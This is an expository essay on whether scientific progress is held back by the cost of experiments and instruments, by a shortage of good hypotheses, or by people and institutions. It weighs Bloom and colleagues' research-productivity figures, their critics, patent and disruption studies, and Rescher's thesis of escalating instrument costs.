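# Is scientific progress limited by research costs and instruments, or by ideas?

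## What does it mean for cost, instruments or ideas to limit science?

Scientific research needs hypotheses about how something works or what might work, people who can judge them, equipment and materials, and tests that show which hypotheses hold. A shortage of any of these can slow research, and economists and philosophers have argued for decades about which shortage matters most. Some point to the price of experiments and the instruments they require. Others think that good ideas are scarce, or that the problem is the supply of trained people and the institutions that fund and organise them. The answer affects how a government or company should spend its research money, and it has become more urgent now that artificial intelligence (AI) produces hypotheses and analyses at very low cost. Progress should speed up a great deal if science was short of hypotheses, but if it was short of tests,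 much of what AI produces will go unused.

### Two meanings of "idea"

People use the word "idea" for both what goes into research and what comes out of it. A chemist who suspects that a certain molecule will block a certain protein has an idea. In the economist's sense, so does the company that has shown that the molecule works and now sells it as a drug. Here, a hypothesis is a proposed answer, design or explanation that nobody has tested yet, and an advance is a tested result that adds to knowledge or technology.

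The best-known claim in this debate, that ideas are getting harder to find, is about advances rather than hypotheses. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define an idea as a proportional improvement in productivity, so a steady flow of ideas means steady percentage growth. They grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

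Bloom and colleagues split growth into two factors, research effort and research productivity. They measure research effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. If skilled workers earn $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs 40 people and spends the rest of the money on microscopes and chemicals. Research productivity is the growth that each unit of effort brings. Bloom and colleagues found it falling almost everywhere they looked, but the cause can't be identified from the fall alone, because more expensive microscopes, worse hypotheses and slower funding committees would all lower measured productivity in the same way. On the economics site VoxEU, they compared research to drilling for oil, where the cost of extracting the oil matters more than how much remains underground.

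Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on the measure. Suppose a field has a stock of 1,000 advances and its scientists add 50 in a year, which is 5% growth. Later the same number of scientists add 80 a year to a stock of 4,000, which is 2%. Research productivity in Bloom's sense has fallen by more than half, yet each scientist makes more advances than before. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, point out that ideas could be getting easier to find if we count advances per scientist, and they think this is true of the semiconductor industry. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count patents instead and find, in 45 years of data on US firms, that patents per unit of research input have risen. A patent is an uncertain sign of an advance, though, since many patented inventions come to nothing.

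Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, used "idea" in the other sense, to mean a hypothesis. He modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties, and concluded that our ability to process potential ideas into usable form limits growth long before the supply of potential ideas does. In a version by the economist Charles Jones, an idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, which gives 2<sup>N</sup> possible recipes, and research consists of evaluating them. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and fifty make more than a quadrillion. Hypotheses can therefore be plentiful while advances get more expensive, so Weitzman and Bloom don't contradict each other. Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2020), in *Complexity and Growth*, set the two views side by side under the heading "Too Few Ideas? Or Too Many?"

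### Four stages of research

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages, using the search for a drug as their running example. The first stage is choosing a question. Researchers often choose one because of a surprise, such as a result that conflicts with theory, or a gap, such as the lack of any known molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. This stage requires data and the attention of trained people, because only someone who knows what to expect can notice that something is odd.

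The team then forms a hypothesis. It combines what it already knows to work out where an answer might lie, such as in a particular family of small molecules, and what would count as success. This step requires existing knowledge, time to master it, and judgment about which few of the countless combinations are worth considering.

The team then has to design something specific to test, such as a molecule in drug discovery or, in a science that seeks explanations, an experiment whose outcome would differ if the explanation were wrong. Design requires computing power and data on earlier successes, and Agrawal and colleagues think AI's clearest results so far have come at this stage. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids.

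Testing in most fields requires materials, machines and time. To test how a molecule affects a protein, for example, someone must make the molecule, combine it with the protein and measure what happens. *Scaling Science* (2026) lists the samples that experiments use up, the measurements on instruments, and the time spent waiting for reactions to run and cultures to grow. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, adds accelerator beam time, telescope observing schedules, and the safety reviews that may have to come before an instrument can run. Prices vary enormously and do not all move in the same direction. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing a drug has risen. In mathematics, testing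 means checking a proof, which a computer can do.

Researchers move back and forth between these stages. A failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design, as DeBardeleben observes, and an unexpected result may call for a new hypothesis. Later hypotheses therefore depend partly on earlier tests, so a laboratory that can afford few tests may also form poorer hypotheses.

### Binding constraints, with an example

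An input can be scarce without limiting progress. The binding constraint is the input for which a little more spending would produce the most additional advances. The term comes from development economics, where analysts use it to decide which of a poor country's problems to tackle first. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that the diagnosis is always relative, so nobody can say that a lack of skills limits a country's growth without also looking at roads, finance and everything else that skilled workers need.

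Suppose a laboratory has 100 new hypotheses each year and money for 10 tests. It picks the 10 more or less at random, and its hit rate, the share of tests that succeed, is 5%. It therefore makes half an advance a year on average. The table compares three ways to help it.

| Change | Hypotheses a year | Tests a year | Hit rate | Advances a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
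| Twice the hypotheses | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Twice the tests | 100 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Better ranking before testing | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

This laboratory would gain nothing from another hundred hypotheses of the same quality, but better hypotheses can replace tests. If a test costs $100,000, a ranking method that doubles the hit rate is worth up to $1 million a year, because getting the same number of hits without it would take ten more tests.

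This result depends on the laboratory picking hypotheses at random. About five of the 100 hypotheses are right. If the laboratory could rank them perfectly, it would find all five with its first five tests and have money left over. The number of hypotheses would then limit progress, and doubling it to 200 would double the advances to ten. The value of an extra hypothesis therefore depends on how well people or machines can tell good hypotheses from bad ones before testing them.

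DeBardeleben describes a recent benchmark in which scores based on a model's confidence ranked hypotheses better than a language model asked to judge them. Even those scores were far from reliable, and the benchmark used hypotheses that had already been published. Ranking candidates one at a time can also hide a mistake they all share, so the ten top-ranked tests may all fail for the same reason.

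Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity near zero, since spare frames can't make up for a missing wheel, and the scarcer part limits how many bicycles can be built. At an elasticity of one, a proportional gain in one input can make up for an equal proportional loss in another. The laboratory in the example shows both cases, because spare hypotheses don't help it, but doubling the hit rate makes up for halving the number of tests. The model of Agrawal and colleagues multiplies the stages together, so improving any of them raises output. Jones and Tonetti, who model automation across the whole economy, put the elasticity between tasks well below one and call the slow-improving tasks "weak links". How much AI can do for research depends largely on which of these models is closer to the truth.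 *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) lists three things that decide AI's effect on a field: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks.

### Three positions

One view is that cost and instruments limit science. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that equal steps of progress need ever larger spending on the technology of observation. More recently, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have argued that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the money and physical resources for testing become the bottleneck. Without large investment in laboratories, they say, AI will only move the backlog to experimental testing. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, takes a similar view but considers the objection that choosing what to test and interpreting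 the results are themselves reasoning, so capable AI should make those cheaper too. DeBardeleben replies that no model has access to a measurement that nobody has made. That seems right, but it shows only that some tests are unavoidable, not how many, and a laboratory that ranks its hypotheses well may need few.

On the opposing view, science lacks the right hypotheses, and testing the wrong ones more can't make up for that. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) comes close to this view. It accepts that physical experiments may still determine how fast science advances, but argues that the deeper change is that AI can explore a wider range of hypotheses, such as whole families of theories of gravity, and help choose the next experiment better.

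Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the appeal with the case of Richard Robson, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Robson combined copper ions with four-armed molecules at a time when most chemists would have expected a tangle. Reasoning from the structure of diamond, he expected an orderly crystal, and he got one with large cavities. It opened up a vast class of materials called metal-organic frameworks. Much later, scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech drew on 40 million simulations to screen such frameworks for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the chosen candidates would bind the gas properly, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that it had meant to try out methods, not to settle on materials. The contrast between the two cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because chemists whose equally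 odd hunches failed did not win prizes, and nobody knows how many tests the whole profession ran for each success like Robson's.

The remaining position is that people and institutions are the main limit. DeBardeleben writes that expert time now limits every part of research, since a scientist who spends the day reading cannot spend it testing. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones, which found that inventors file their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams than they used to, apparently because they have more to learn before they can contribute. Institutions matter because somebody has to choose what to fund, approve experiments and answer for the results.

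The Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, offers a broader version in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. The essay starts from Fort and colleagues' finding that firms still turn research into patents, and patents into growth, about as well as they used to, but that something common to all firms drags growth down. Possible causes discussed in the essay include the slow spread of new methods from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour force, and lobbying by large incumbents. These may well explain sluggish economies, but they explain slow science less well because most of them take effect after an advance has left the laboratory.

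### Evidence that could separate them

Development economists have faced the same problem with countries, and their method also applies to science. In *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, Lippolis (2022) sets out Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner's four signs that a constraint binds.

A high price is one sign of a binding constraint because, as Harvard's Growth Lab explains, such a constraint is usually in short supply. But committees often ration access to scientific facilities, so the sign may be a long queue for a telescope rather than a high fee. If universities outbid each other for a few researchers while instruments sit unused, the constraint is more likely to be people.

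If a factor limits science, changing it should also change scientific output. Equipment mattered if a laboratory stops producing results after losing it, while greater harm from losing a few leading scientists would show that people mattered. AI is in effect a large experiment of this kind, because it multiplies hypotheses while leaving most instruments unchanged. But AI also helps scientists rank hypotheses and analyze results, so a rise in advances would not by itself show that science had been short of hypotheses.

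People also try to get round whatever holds them back. Researchers who run simulations or search old health records because trials are slow are acting as though testing were the constraint. Tomašev and colleagues recommend both practices for narrowing down hypotheses, but warn that neither replaces an experiment, because simulations are often crude approximations and past records establish correlations but not causes.

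Finally, researchers who need the least of the scarce input should make the most progress. If AI speeds up mathematics far more than biology, that suggests the cost of physical tests was holding biology back. But AI would have an advantage in mathematics even if laboratories were free, because mathematics has precisely stated problems and exact ways to check answers.

Lippolis cites critics of the method who ask why one should remove one constraint completely when easing two by half might work as well, and who note that the method cannot be used to predict which constraint will bind next. Both complaints apply to research. If the laboratory in the example bought ten times as many tests, it could try all 100 of its hypotheses every year and would make five advances. Spending more on equipment would then produce no more advances until somebody thought of a new hypothesis to test.

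## Does each advance take more research than it used to?

If some input limits science more than it used to, each advance should now take more research. Bloom and colleagues tried to measure this for technologies with decades of recorded progress. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity, the growth from each unit of research effort, stays constant. In those models, a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year forever, and twice as many researchers would double the growth rate.

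### The measurements

Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree. Effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level.

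If research effort in 1971 is counted as 1, effort in 2014 was 18. Research productivity fell from 35 points of growth per unit of effort to 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9, which is one eighteenth of its 1971 level. Dividing the natural logarithm of 18, 2.89, by the 43 years in between gives a fall of 6.7% a year, or 6.8% with the unrounded data. At that rate research productivity halves about every ten years.

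The figure of 18 depends on which research spending is counted, but every version shows a large fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues got 8 when they weighted each firm's budget by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. The weighting matters because that share fell at Intel from 75% in 1970 to 8% by 2010. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since in 1971 it was young and did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

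The table gives their main results. It uses the narrower measure of crop research (breeding and genetic modification only) and the broader measure of medical research (all publications on the disease).

| What improved | Period | Research effort grew by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 6.8% |
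| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 7.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 3.8 | 3.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 6.8% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.7% |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 11.1% |
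| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 5.1% |

Some of these estimates are more robust than others. If crop research includes work on pesticides and herbicides, research productivity falls less, and in cotton it rises by 1.3% a year. The choice of measure matters even more in medicine. When only publications that report clinical trials are counted, the fall in research productivity goes from a factor of 1.2 to 4.8 for cancer, and from 5.3 to 25 for heart disease. New drugs per unit of research effort fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014.

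The figures for firms probably overstate the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues followed listed US companies over two to four decades and measured research output by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Companies tend to grow fast when they are small and slow down as they mature, while their research budgets keep rising. Some of the measured fall may therefore be due to companies maturing.

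For the economy as a whole, the output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. The input is all investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research but also includes software, books, music and films. Productivity growth slowed by less than half over the period, so nearly all of the 41-fold fall in output per unit of input comes from the rise in input, as it does for chips.

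Research productivity can fall quickly even when a field isn't running out of ideas. Bloom and colleagues also measured how much research productivity drops for each step the technology takes. They assume that it is proportional to *A*<sup>−β</sup>, where *A* is the level of the technology and β measures how steeply the difficulty rises. Chips improved by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. Each doubling of transistor counts then lowers research productivity by about 13%. For the whole economy β is 3.4, and doubling the productivity level would lower research productivity by about 90%. By this measure, difficulty rises less steeply in chips than in any of their other cases. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because demand for better chips justified enormous spending, and the industry went through many doublings.

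### What dividing by a wage hides

Bloom and colleagues have a good reason to divide research spending by a wage instead of counting dollars. Research budgets grow as an economy gets richer, so dividing growth by dollars would make research productivity appear to fall even if the same number of researchers kept growth at the same rate.

But dividing a budget by a wage doesn't show what the money bought. Suppose two chip firms each employ 1,000 researchers at $100,000 a year and spend $100 million a year on equipment. Each firm's budget is $200 million, which counts as 2,000 researchers. Forty years later, the wage is $200,000. The first firm still has 1,000 researchers, but its machines now cost $1.8 billion a year. The second has 5,000 researchers and spends $1 billion a year on machines, because it has to try five times as many designs to find one that works. Each now spends $2 billion,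 which counts as 10,000 researchers. If their chips improve at the same rate as before, research productivity has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level at both firms.

The 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips could come from costly instruments or from poor hypotheses, so it is not evidence for either side of the dispute over what limits science.

The medical cases are more informative here because Bloom and colleagues could not find spending by disease and counted publications and trials instead. The price of a trial is therefore not part of the calculation. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. More expensive trials cannot explain that decline. Either the treatments tested brought smaller gains, more of the trials failed, or researchers published more for the same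 amount of work. Survival also depends on screening and on how quickly hospitals adopt a treatment, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Other economists have tried to separate the effects of people and equipment directly. Fort and colleagues cite recent work by Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, and by Ekerdt. In this work, research staff and equipment complement each other, and a decline in equipment makes advances harder to achieve. If this is right, a shortage of equipment explains at least part of the fall in research productivity in the aggregate figures.

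### Percentages or absolute steps

Most critics have questioned the other half of the ratio, the growth rate. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, ask what happens if each advance adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort, so on that assumption research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Both calculations use the same data, and the curve of transistor counts doesn't show which assumption is right.

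In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short post on the website of an American think tank, the writer finds it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the baseline. Some 25 doublings since the early 1970s have made chips about 32 million times as dense. It shouldn't be surprising, on this view, that the next doubling takes far more people than the first one did. A second post, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, raises the same doubt about the choice of benchmark. The OECD gives a less extreme example. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year. That is steady progress in bushels but a slowdown in percentages. (Bloom and colleagues, who counted research on corn alone and over a longer period, found that it had grown at least fivefold.)

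Bloom and colleagues replied to Guzey's essay before it was published. They agree that advances have no natural unit, and say they chose exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards. They add that if even linear progress takes exponentially growing research, exponential progress is certainly getting harder. This seems right, and it settles the matter for anyone concerned with economic growth. But it doesn't show whether a researcher today achieves less than one did in 1971, which is what most people take "ideas are getting harder to find" to mean.

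Guzey and colleagues also object that the measure of progress changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life because life expectancy has grown along a roughly straight line, but they measure crop progress in percentages, even though yields have grown the same way. If the measure is chosen to make past progress look steady, the result depends only on whether the number of researchers rose. In medicine, the choice matters less than this objection suggests. By Guzey and colleagues' own calculation, using percentage growth in life expectancy would still give a 1.9-fold fall in research productivity between 1975 and 2006. To get even a 1.2-fold increase, they had to assume that life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of advances.

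Their criticism of total factor productivity is stronger. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Since total factor productivity can fall while technology plainly improves, it is a poor measure of how many advances researchers make, which considerably weakens the 41-fold figure.

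The critique is less convincing on chips. Guzey and colleagues start from the narrower estimate of 8 and halve it, assuming that half of semiconductor research now has nothing to do with transistor density. They divide by four because talented people may have left for software companies, and by two again because old firms are slow. The result implies that research productivity doubled. But they chose all these assumptions to push the number in one direction, and they say it is implausible that the effort behind each doubling of transistor density stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that as many equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. The exercise does show that the exact figure of 18 is unreliable.

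### Counting patents instead

All of these measurements infer advances from growth. Fort and colleagues count patents instead, and also ask how patents relate to growth. They linked US patents to census records of every private American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021, so they could study software and service companies as well as manufacturers. They found the same divergence as Bloom and colleagues. Research spending rose about threefold, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

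Patents per dollar of research spending, however, rose by about half. Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s the increase was more than 4.5%. They adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than wages, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. Skilled wages have generally risen faster than prices, so adjusting for wages would make research input grow more slowly and patents per unit of input rise even more.

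Fort and colleagues then tested whether firms in general were patenting less than their research would predict. They found a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of those was the most obvious version, which compares patents granted with research spending. They acknowledge that this result gives some support to the view that patents have become harder to get.

They found that the link between patents and growth had not weakened. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had growth in sales per worker that was 1.2 points higher, and by 2012 to 2017 the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that patents don't explain, however, rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily to near its level of the late 1970s.

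These results count against Bloom and colleagues only if patents measure advances, and patents miss some because firms keep many inventions secret. Some patents are worthless, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both counts rose relative to research spending over the whole period, though breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet, then collapsed, and had only begun to recover by the end.

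The kinds of firms behind the patents also changed. Manufacturers produced 73% of breakthroughs in the 1970s and 12% in the 2010s, when software, telecommunications and data companies produced 37%. Patents per research dollar rose across all firms but fell slightly among listed firms, which earlier studies relied on. A software invention usually needs no laboratory, so some of the overall rise may come from a move towards fields where testing is cheap. That would fit the view that test costs matter, but it would leave open whether a chemist or a chip designer gets as much for the money as before. The comparisons within firms reduce this problem but can't remove it, because firms change what they work on.

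Both studies could also be right, because firms can file more patents each year while the stock of patents grows no faster in percentage terms, as Fort and colleagues point out about their own estimates. However, they find that the total stock of US patents did grow faster over their period, with large swings, which one would not expect if advances were becoming scarce.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

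In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used citations to measure how much new work changes its field. A paper or patent counts as disruptive if later work cites it but not the older work it cites, since it seems to have replaced what came before. It counts as consolidating if later work cites both. Scores run from −1 (most consolidating) to 1 (most disruptive). Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score fell steeply over several decades, by more than 90% for papers. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same each year while the total number of papers and patents grew enormously. This resembles the finding for chips, where output also stayed steady while research effort grew much larger.

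Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that the fall came from faulty data. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score once it is cited, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. Such records are more common among older papers, and when Holst and colleagues looked up the originals, most did have references. A plotting error had also hidden these records from the published charts. After accounting for the records, Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to their shrinking share of the data.

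Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that they still found a statistically significant decline for both papers and patents. This was after they left out the records without references and used the dataset and measure that their critics preferred. They also pointed out that their critics' statistical model showed a decline. Some decline therefore probably remains, but the original figure of more than 90% is not safe to use. That decline may not reflect a change in the science, because reference lists have grown longer. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them, which lowers the paper's score.

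### Why research productivity might fall

Fort and colleagues' evidence suggests that the problem is turning inventions into growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025) gives the example of a seed company that keeps developing better varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk. Yields stagnate, and an economist who divides yield growth by research effort concludes that the plant breeders have run out of ideas. The essay cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average US firm's productivity was growing as before while less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of the economy's loss of dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with leaders. Bloom and colleagues mention the related possibility that established companies now do more "defensive" research to protect their position.

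EIG, which employs one of Fort's co-authors, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large number of AI researchers is what a slow economy needs. If the obstacle is in the market, more inventions will help less. But weak markets can't explain everything. The number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on the chip's market share, and the research behind each doubling still grew many times over.

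A second explanation, from Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), is that researchers have a growing amount to learn. They must either study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly, which means they need more colleagues to complete a project. First-time inventors are getting older and teams are getting larger, which is consistent with both responses. If Jones is right, each advance costs more even when good hypotheses are plentiful and instruments are cheap. Fort and colleagues object that Jones uses a model to link these trends to economic growth but doesn't test the link against data. The trends could also have other causes, such as universities demanding longer training.

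The additional researchers may also be less able, because if the best people go into research first, each expansion draws on weaker candidates. Fort and colleagues report that Ekerdt and Wu find this can lower average research productivity, but only temporarily. Bloom and colleagues think their method already accounts for differences in ability, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to measured effort. Guzey and colleagues reply that research salaries vary much less than ability does, so the correction is too small. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues tested a version in which effective effort grows only as actual effort raised to the power of three quarters. For chips, that would turn an 18-fold fall in research productivity into roughly a ninefold one, which is still large.

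The oldest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. The evidence suggests that this happens within a field more than across science as a whole. Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, so discoveries in a young field can get easier for a while. Breakthrough patents came in a burst when computing opened up. Fort and colleagues also cite Teng's work on the drug industry, where chemists discover new functional groups of atoms less often than they used to but make up for it by combining known ones in drugs. The overall pace of science then depends on how often new fields appear, which studies of a single technology can't show. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay posted for comment, accepts that discoveries get harder but argues that progress need not stop as a result.

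But a discovery can be "easy" either because the right hypothesis is obvious or because a cheap test is enough to confirm it. Once the obvious hypotheses are gone, researchers test more wrong ones for each success, whereas running out of cheap tests raises the cost of every test, even if researchers guess as well as before. Researchers could tell the two apart from a laboratory's accounts, which would show how many tests it ran and what each one cost.

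## Do new discoveries need ever costlier instruments?

Nicholas Rescher offered an explanation for falling research productivity long before economists measured the fall. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he set out a thesis of cost escalation, which attributes rising costs to where human beings happen to live in nature rather than to funding agencies or a shortage of clever people.

### Rescher's argument

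In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) describes science as the exploration of a space whose dimensions are physical quantities such as temperature, pressure, field strength and particle speed. Human senses evolved to work in one small region of that space, so scientists started there, using little more than their eyes and hands. Once they had made the discoveries available in that region, they had to move to conditions further from everyday life, such as temperatures near absolute zero, which only machines can produce or detect.

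Rescher assumes that nature is as interesting far away as it is near home, so science need never run out of things to discover. But equipment comes in levels, each roughly ten times as precise, sensitive or powerful as the one before. Each new level lets scientists make a batch of major findings, after which more work at that level yields little. Rescher calls this "discovery saturation". He compares it to the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman who trawls with a two-inch mesh and, however long he stays at sea, can't catch smaller fish until he gets a finer net.

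Each level also costs more than the last. Manufacturers can usually make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, but Rescher thinks this helps researchers little, because the aim at the frontier is to do something first. He gives the example of the emanation electroscope, an instrument from around 1900 that measures how quickly a radioactive gas decays. It reached graduate teaching in the mid-1930s and college courses by 1949, and a cheap model later began to appear in high schools, long after researchers had stopped using theirs.

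Nothing can be colder than absolute zero or travel faster than light, and Rescher argues that each step towards such a limit is exponentially harder than the one before. He calls the whole process an "arms race against nature". In *Priceless Knowledge?*, he concludes that natural science has no theoretical limits, but that what we can afford will hold it back.

Rescher took the idea of treating research as an economic problem from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and he set out Peirce's views in *Peirce and the Economy of Research* (1976). In an 1879 note, Peirce weighed the value of a more precise result against the cost of getting it. He observed that an investigation yields cheap and valuable knowledge at first, but later additions cost more and are worth less. He gave the example of chemistry, where William Wollaston had made major discoveries earlier in the century with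 a few test tubes on a tea tray. By Peirce's time, thousands of chemists with elaborate apparatus were finding nothing of comparable interest.

Peirce also concluded that, because tests cost money, a scientist should often start with the hypotheses that are cheapest to rule out, even if they aren't the most likely. Testing hypotheses in a good order can save as much money as using a cheaper instrument.

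### The law of logarithmic returns

Rescher proposed that the number of major findings in a field, *F*, grows with the logarithm of the total resources it has used, *R*, so *F* = *k* log *R*, where *k* is a constant that differs between fields. Each tenfold increase in total resources therefore adds the same number of major findings. If a field makes ten major findings as its total spending grows from $1 million to $10 million, it makes the next ten as the total grows to $100 million.

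| Total spent so far | Major findings so far | Average cost of the latest ten |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | $0.9 million each |
| $100 million | 20 | $9 million each |
| $1 billion | 30 | $90 million each |
| $10 billion | 40 | $900 million each |

Findings arrive at a steady rate as long as the field's spending grows exponentially, but they slow down once the budget stops growing. If the budget levels off at $100 million a year when total spending has reached $1 billion, the next ten findings take 90 years and the ten after that take 900. Rescher expected a similar slowdown in any society whose economy stopped growing, with science continuing indefinitely but ever more slowly.

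The exploration model gives this law if every level of equipment yields about the same number of major findings and costs a fixed multiple of the level before. But this leaves out falling prices. Suppose each level costs ten times as much as the last, while engineers cut the price of every level by nine tenths each decade. A field could then climb one level a decade forever on the same budget. So costs rise only if engineers cut prices too slowly to offset the higher cost of each new level.

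As Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, explains, Rescher started from the observation that first-rate discoveries had come at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. From this Rescher deduced that returns must be logarithmic, and he then proposed the limits of instruments as the explanation. Cotton-Barratt thinks this explanation applies only in fairly restricted areas and offers a more general one. If a field contains many unrelated problems, the resources needed to solve them range over several orders of magnitude, and researchers tend to start with those that need the least, returns will be roughly logarithmic. This holds whether a problem is hard because it needs a bigger telescope or because it needs ten years of thought.

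Cotton-Barratt also shows how to quantify the law. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds 0.6 months. At that rate, doubling the whole research effort would add about 14 months, and adding another 14 would require doubling it again.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on 19th-century physics and mathematics. It measured investment by the number of people working in a field and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. The law held except in the early phase of each field, when returns grew more like the square root of investment, much faster than the law predicts. The two fields showed no difference, although only physicists needed apparatus. This seems to me the strongest evidence against reading the law as a fact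 about instruments.

The returns also fluctuated widely. Mathematicians kept producing new formulas and theorems at a constant or rising rate per unit of effort, so the decline applied only to the best work.

Much then depends on what counts as the best work. A reviewer of Rescher's later book *Epistemetrics*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to measuring a finding's importance by its citations, since authors also cite work they want to discredit. The reviewer also doubts that theories must get more complicated as knowledge grows, because a new concept can remove old complications. Lists of great discoveries can mislead too, because they have a limited number of places. If judges choose about as many discoveries from each decade, major findings will seem to arrive at a steady rate however fast science is moving.

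### Do discoveries come from instruments?

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that new tools had started more scientific revolutions than new concepts had. In a talk excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, he counted seven revolutions in the past five hundred years that began with concepts, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and quantum mechanics, and about twenty that began with tools, such as Galileo's use of the telescope. Dyson didn't list the twenty, so nobody can check the count. In his view, new tools reveal things that need explaining, rather than explaining old things in new ways as concepts do. Mein Naturwissenschaftsblog's *kuhn and galison* (2019) gives Dyson's milder view that progress needs both, and that the historians Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about concepts, and Peter Galison, who wrote about tools, differ mainly in emphasis.

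Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale and an expert on old instruments such as the astrolabe, made a similar case in the early 1980s. He thought historians gave too much credit to theory and too little to the craft of making instruments. In the 1960s he had also suggested that the cost of science grows with the square of the number of scientists, so twice as many scientists would cost four times as much.

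In *Redefining the scientific method*, Alexander Krauss (2024), of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, assembled a far larger dataset of 761 major discoveries. It includes all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from seven books on the hundred greatest scientists. Krauss used the original publications to see how the discoverers had worked. They made observations in 94% of cases, tested a hypothesis in 81% and ran an experiment in 75%. In every case they used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument.

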